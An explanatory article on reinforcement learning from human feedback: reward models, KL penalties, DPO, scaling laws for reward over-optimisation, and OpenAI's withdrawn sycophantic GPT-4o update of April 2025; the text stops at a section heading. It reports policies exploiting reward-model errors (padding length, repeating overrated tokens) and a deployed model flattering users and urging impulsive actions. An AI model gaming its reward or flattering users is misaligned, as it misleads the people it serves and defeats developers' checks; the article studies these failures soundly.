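# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: over-optimisation to particular preferences and adaptation to unseen ones

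## How RLHF turns human comparisons into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but a plausible continuation of a question may not answer it. To make answers more likely, RLHF has people compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

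The score is a proxy for human preferences, based on particular people's judgements of particular responses. Training strongly optimises the language model to raise this score, so the model can fit it too closely or work poorly for people and purposes that had no part in producing it. Whether and how this happens depends on the details of training.

### From Atari games to assistants

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule that produces this number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of clips from Atari games and robot simulations,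 each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Training can take thousands of hours of play, too many for a person to rate every action, so they trained a neural network to predict the human choices and used its predictions to reward the agent. Later work on language also used a learned predictor of human choices.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to written requests of all kinds and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the InstructGPT paper's three steps were the accepted way to turn a language model into an assistant around the time ChatGPT appeared.

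### Demonstrations and comparisons

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The assistant produced by this and the later steps is usually called an instruction-tuned model.

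The next step is to collect preference comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to one prompt, and a person says which is best. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine.

A preference comparison records one person's choice, made under someone's guidelines and usually about a request that someone else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors, chosen with a screening test. Most of the contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone, and the researchers concede that they could guess wrong. When labelling training data, the contractors also followed written instructions to put helpfulness to the user first.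 Stiennon and colleagues went further in their summarisation work by defining a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, and training the labellers to agree with them.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model turns these choices into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(y) for response y. It can be smaller than the model it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train language models of up to 175 billion parameters.

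Nobody ever tells the reward model what number a response deserves. It has only the comparisons, so it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one response scores 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring response 73 times in 100. The figure is 88 for a difference of 2 and 50 for equal scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. In both systems only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

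Some versions multiply the difference by a constant, κ, that represents how reliable the comparisons are. People's choices are less noisy when κ is larger, and at high values they nearly always choose the response they value more, even when the two are close. The formula above has κ = 1. With κ = 3, people would choose the better response 95 times in 100 for the same one-point gap.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the higher-scoring response. If they pick the other one, the loss is 1.31 and training moves the two scores closer together.

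### Optimising the policy

In the last step, the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It receives a prompt, writes a complete response and gets one score for the whole response. No human judges the responses at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

If the score were all that counted, the policy could wander into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. A second model therefore serves as an anchor. This is the reference policy π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the policy π pays for moving away from it:

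maximise: expected r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If the policy always gives a response that the reference gives half the time, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. If the reference gives that response once in a thousand times, the divergence is 6.9. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

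Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are more reliable.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reason takes only a few lines. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. What remains is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*.

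The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's response probabilities by reward. Suppose the reference produces response A 60% of the time and response B 40%, and B scores one point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces B about 64% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same one-point difference raises that to more than 99.99%. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its score.

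Developers cannot compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues before them, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, makes the ones that score better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy changes in one update. They applied the KL penalty at each token. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original next-token training, to keep the policy from losing abilities that the reward model did not measure.

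*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula above, in which the reward of a response is β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term β log Z that is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers one response to another then depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so the policy serves as its own reward model and developers can train it directly on the recorded comparisons. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates for pairs that the current policy still orders wrongly. However, the equivalence holds at the optimum, and training seldom reaches it exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*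 (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that nothing in DPO actively keeps the policy near the reference during training, as the explicit penalty does in PPO.

### What has joined RLHF since

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubric-based rewards, another language model scores the response against a list of explicit criteria. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Verifiable rewards therefore can't be used to judge the quality of a condolence letter, for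 example.

In Lambert's account, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 added a small stage of training with verifiable rewards after a large stage of preference training. DeepSeek R1 then made verifiable rewards the main part of training and kept preference reward models for a mixed final stage. By 2026, several developers were training a separate model for each domain and combining these into one model.

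Such recipes vary widely in how much RLHF they use. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, with a verifier scoring the outcome in each domain. The team used preference pairs for two of the smaller K2 models, but mined them from the models' own repetitive output to stop the models getting stuck in loops. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat and in matching human preferences that the developers trained primarily with RLHF.

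Reward models have also changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still describes the classic kind, which gives a single score and was fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Other recipes use a generative reward model, a language model that reads the candidate responses and judges them in text before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) chose this kind because earlier work had reported that it generalises better and is less open to exploitation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative model compares every pair among the policy's responses to a prompt. For the Nemotron 3.5 teacher, it compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model and averages its scores over several rubrics. The training data for these judges still include human comparisons, but the comparisons now pass through one more model before they affect the policy.

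### One score for every rater

The Bradley-Terry formula uses a single reward function, r(y), with no term for who is choosing. The data also omit this information. In Rafailov and colleagues' formulation, each record holds a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Even when developers know which contractor made which choice, they leave that information out before fitting begins.

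A reward model in effect treats disagreement between people as noise. Suppose ten people compare a short answer with a long one, and seven choose the short one. The best-fitting reward model scores the short answer about 0.85 higher, because sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.7. It would fit the same gap for ten people who all lean slightly towards the short answer and would each choose it 70% of the time if asked repeatedly. Three people in the first group prefer the long answer and nobody in the second does, but the reward model treats the two groups as identical. How far the policy then enlarges that gap depends largely on β, the weight on the KL penalty.

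Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not fix this. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that when raters differ in taste, the mix of tastes cannot be recovered from pairwise choices alone, only from rankings of three or more responses. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss function splits each one into pairs. A single score also cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as people sometimes do when they judge different pairs on different qualities.

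Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to broader human values. Whether one group's preferences are good enough for everybody else is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the task. Most people want code that works, for example, but they differ more in what they want from advice on a divorce.

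### Three failures and three kinds of "unseen"

Lambert notes that users of early chat models often complained of "too much RLHF". The phrase covers several problems with different causes and solutions.

Training a policy against a reward model can exploit the reward model's errors. Every reward model has some, and an optimiser that looks for high scores will tend to find outputs that the model scores too highly. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward, and the score that an experiment takes as the truth is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving or starts to fall, and researchers have measured where that point lies. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, because the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts too,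 and the fault lies in the reward itself. For example, if a reward model gives extra credit for certain rare tokens, the policy may learn to repeat them.

A reward model with no errors of that kind can still reduce many preferences to one. It may predict the average choice perfectly, yet the policy trained on it may give a large share of users answers they did not want. For example, if 60 out of 100 users prefer brisk answers and 40 prefer thorough ones, the trained model may give all 100 brisk answers. A more accurate reward model of the same design would not help the other 40.

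The remaining failure is a loss of in-context steerability, which is a model's capacity to depart from its default behaviour when the prompt gives it reason to. Preference training establishes a default, and a strong default can be hard to shift. For example, a user asks for blunt criticism of a poem and no encouragement, but the model opens with two compliments. This failure makes the loss of varied tastes worse, because a default that suits only the majority does much more harm when other users cannot change it through their prompts.

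Claims that a trained model copes with what it has not seen need the same care, because "unseen" has three meanings.

The most familiar kind of unseen case is a new prompt, where the people and their standards stay the same. For example, a model trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries might be asked to summarise a newspaper article.

A new person is somebody who contributed no comparisons, and whose taste may differ from that of the people who did. For example, a retired farmer might ask an everyday question of an assistant trained on the comparisons of forty contractors, and find its answer fussy where they had found it thorough. Ouyang and colleagues tested new prompts and new people separately. They used prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training, and they hired a second set of labelers who had produced no training data.

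A new criterion is a standard of judgment that the training comparisons never revealed, and it can arise even when the person and prompt are familiar. For example, if the two answers in each training pair were equally hard to read, a teacher might now want the answer that a nine-year-old can follow. The raters may have cared about reading level all along, but their choices could not show it, so the reward model could not learn it.

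## Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Moderate optimisation against a flawed reward model usually helps, because most of the responses it scores highly really are better. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because it requires measuring the true quality of the policy's responses at many points during optimisation, which would take a great many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using another model in place of human judges.

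Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the adage to a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The adage gives no quantities. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy can move before the measure fails, and what changes that distance.

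### A model in place of the human judges

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, they labelled whichever response this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred one, however small the difference. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, using only the preference labels and not the gold scores. The researchers dropped two even smaller proxies that performed barely better than chance.

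The researchers then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and measured the gold score of the results. They used either reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

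One of their sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates this. With n = 10, the winning answer, a sponge, has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner is a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score recovers with n = 30,000. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

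### The two curves and their peaks

To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. It comes out in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling there is an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. For a single random response, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has u below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ. The chosen response therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ relative to the initial policy, and the average logarithm of that ratio over chosen responses is log n − (n − 1)/n. This value does not depend on the language model or the reward model, as long as no two responses tie. It is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only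 about 10 for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the average gold score relative to the initial policy, which starts at 0. Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fitted their measurements:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The positive coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

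Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·exp(a/b − 1). Past their peaks, both curves fall back to the level of the initial policy. This happens at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n, which is four times its KL, and at e times the peak's distance for reinforcement learning, which is about 7.4 times its KL.

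For best-of-n with invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 responses. The score would fall back to zero at 16 nats, which would require choosing among about 24 million. In this example, a developer who samples 300 responses instead of 147 loses very little.

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many datasets after the fact, so predicting new data is a stronger test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula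 for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with d.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies held up better. As the number of parameters in the reward model grew, the coefficients changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of size. In the reinforcement-learning runs a single value of a served for every size, and only b fell. Since b sits in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. With a = 1, a fall in b from 0.4 to 0.3 would shift the peak from about 20 nats to about 106, and raise the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. (These values are again invented.)

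More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not pass the threshold with noticeably fewer comparisons, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score.

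In this experiment, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses faster than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

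The result for the KL penalty is more awkward, because the penalty is the standard safeguard. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty worked like early stopping, making the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this finding depends on training settings. If it holds, a large β limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not improve the gold score at that distance.

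KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached its peak gold score, and then declined, at a much larger KL than best-of-n did, partly because a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting its reward. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

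### Why simple noise cannot explain the fall

The most obvious explanation for over-optimisation is that the proxy is noisy. Suppose the proxy score of a response is its true value X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. A response can get a high score by being good or by being lucky, and selection for high scores favours both. For a response with proxy score s, the expected true value is

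s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If value and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses by proxy score would then give an average score of about 4.6, in units of the standard deviation of X, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. Choosing by true value would give an average of 3.2. The error therefore lowers the true value of the chosen response from 3.2 to 2.3, and makes its proxy score twice its true value on average.

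But the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true value. Going from 1,000 responses to 60,000 would raise it again, to about 3.0. Noise of this kind can make the gains smaller than expected but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, and concluded that there must be another cause as well.

The effect of optimisation may depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared light-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly. It proved that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an enormous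 proxy reward but are no better than the initial model and barely differ from it.

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can exploit the proxy by very occasionally writing a vastly overrated response. To raise the average proxy score by c, it can give probability c/t to responses whose score exceeds t. This adds roughly (c/t)·log(1/P) to the KL divergence, where P is the initial policy's probability of such a response. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the increase in KL shrinks towards zero as t rises. The KL penalty then offers hardly any protection, because it depends on how far the probabilities move and not on how bad the rare responses are.

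So far, real reward models do not seem to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Inserting the best sequence into 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to construct heavy-tailed rewards artificially.

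The error may also depend on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi extended that work to errors that are correlated with the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises with the proxy, whatever the correlation. They call this benign, although the proxy becomes less informative among the highest-scoring cases. They also constructed a heavy-tailed error, dependent on the goal, for which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

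If the true value and the proxy's error are jointly normally distributed, the expected true value is a linear function of the proxy score. The line can slope down if the error varies more than the true value and has a strong negative correlation with it, but it can't rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed. That pattern requires the relation between the proxy and the true value to change as the proxy score increases.

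Gao and colleagues think this is mainly what happened. The proxy learned from ordinary responses by the initial policy, and optimisation pushes towards responses that were rare or absent among them. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well after the extra words stop helping. They had seen very long answers in other experiments. On this reading, b measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, and it falls with reward-model size because larger reward models extrapolate better. This is plausible, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, which theirs could not.

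The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in treating these curves as proof of Goodhart's law. The mathematics above includes cases in which a flawed measure is still an adequate target, and only measurement can show whether a particular reward model is one of them.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset, and its verdicts took the place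 of the gold score.

With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When β allowed the policy to move far, the best results often came after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected response, was the least prone to the problem, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none.

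The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they aren't enough to determine which formula describes it.

The cause differs somewhat from the one in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair have changed relative to each other, so it does not directly constrain the many responses that appear in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory records, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. Splitting all the probability evenly between those two responses minimises the loss, but so does giving each the same tiny probability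 and the rest to the third, which nobody has judged. In a toy experiment with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences, while the probability of both recorded sequences fell.

Over-optimisation is also hard to detect during training. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at predicting which response won had little or no correlation with the quality of its own summaries. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but win rate still rose and then fell as that distance grew.

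### Collecting fresh comparisons

If the proxy fails because the policy has moved beyond its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on what the policy now writes, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model at each stage and the same a and b throughout. The final gold score is then

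R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which is higher by b·d·log k than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two gains as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each additional round is worth less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated the practice with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. They ran four rounds, gathering preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. After the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero for policies that moved beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the better setups kept gold scores positive even beyond that distance, and proxy and gold scores were much closer. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation persisted in every setup.

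The details made a large difference, and the best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time from the supervised fine-tuned model. Pooling gave the last reward model about four times as much data as training on the latest round alone, which may explain much of pooling's advantage. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear benefit with the smaller proxies but helped more with the larger ones.

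Continuing each round from the previous policy worked worst. Once such a policy had over-optimised, new comparisons did not help it recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula above describes a policy that continues in this way, but it assumes the same a and b at every stage. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged optimisation, which had left the policy's output with too little variety. Their result suggests that new comparisons are more useful for preventing over-optimisation than for reversing it.

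### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K)).

How much the policy can improve depends on how far it is allowed to move and how much the reward model has learned. The smaller of the two sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one does not help.

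They derive this from a simplified world in which the gold reward of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The limit from K is σ√(2K), which matches the early part of the curves of Gao and colleagues, where reward rises with d. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this world, give no information about any others. About 2pM of those responses are relevant to the prompt, and the most anyone can do is pick the best of them.

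The rest is a standard bound on the largest of many normal draws. Let Z be the reward of the best relevant response in the comparisons, measured from the average, or zero if none is above average. For any positive t, the expected value of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected gain cannot exceed log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The choice of t that makes this smallest gives

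gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

This ceiling rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is about 3.77σ for M = 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000. Doubling the data again to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%, to 5.29σ. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, because doubling M adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to log M. In best-of-n sampling, twice the data justifies sampling about twice as many responses.

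To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten versions of a proxy, using from 600 to all 300,000 comparisons. For each version, they increased n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached.

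For the 0.6-billion proxy, the proposed law, the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for M and 80% for the square root of M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the proposed law. For the two larger proxies, the proposed law fit significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits worsened, and log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Returns to data do seem to diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

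The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more comparisons with the effect of more varied ones. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and used no human preferences, leaving tests with a newly trained policy and with human preferences to future work.

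The theory also does not explain why the measured curves fall, since its formula only flattens out when K exceeds log M. The proof assumes an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response they provide no evidence about is rated as average. Optimising this proxy harder brings no gain but does no harm. The measured curves fall because trained reward models are sometimes overconfident about responses unlike any in their training data.

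### One fixed judge

Nearly all of these results rely on a gold model in place of the truth, and that model also makes errors. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues, the winning answer at n = 30,000 is a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. The policy has improved by the experiment's standard, but most people would say it has gone from the right answer to a wrong one. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The experiment captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, such as when a labeller picks a response that only appears to be good. A deployed product has both kinds of mismatch and no gold curve to check against, as OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 illustrates.

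A gold model also applies a single standard. Its noiseless labels always match its scores, and the noisy labels that Aouad and colleagues drew add only random errors around those scores, so they don't represent the choices of several people with different tastes. Suppose the gold model favours brief answers and a proxy learns this perfectly. Proxy and gold scores would then agree at every distance, and the experiment would show no over-optimisation, no matter how short the answers became or how many users wanted long ones.

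## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

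Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many of them now used it for deeply personal advice.

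### What the checks missed

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

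Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its launch reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

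### How several small changes could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects the result. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

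An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer and a candid one equally often, and the combined reward scores the flattering answer 0.25 points lower. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer less than 1% of the time. Suppose also that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.1. Any one change alone raises the rate to about 5%, which is all that testing the changes separately would show, but two together raise it to about 27% and all three to about 73%.

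This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published no experiment removing one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the thumbs ratings alone would have caused the problem. OpenAI's two accounts also differ. In the first, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as something it already used in training. In the second, it described the reward based on those ratings as new and as one cause among several. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. The episode resembles the rise and fall of true reward in experiments with a gold model, but OpenAI released no measurements taken during training that could show such a curve.

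Other companies have trained models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a design for training Meta's chatbot with three reward models. One predicts whether a user will give a response a "Love" reaction, another learns from expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness, and the third penalises harmful responses. As at OpenAI, the other signals have to counteract any flaws in the users' approval signal.

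### Why people approve of agreement

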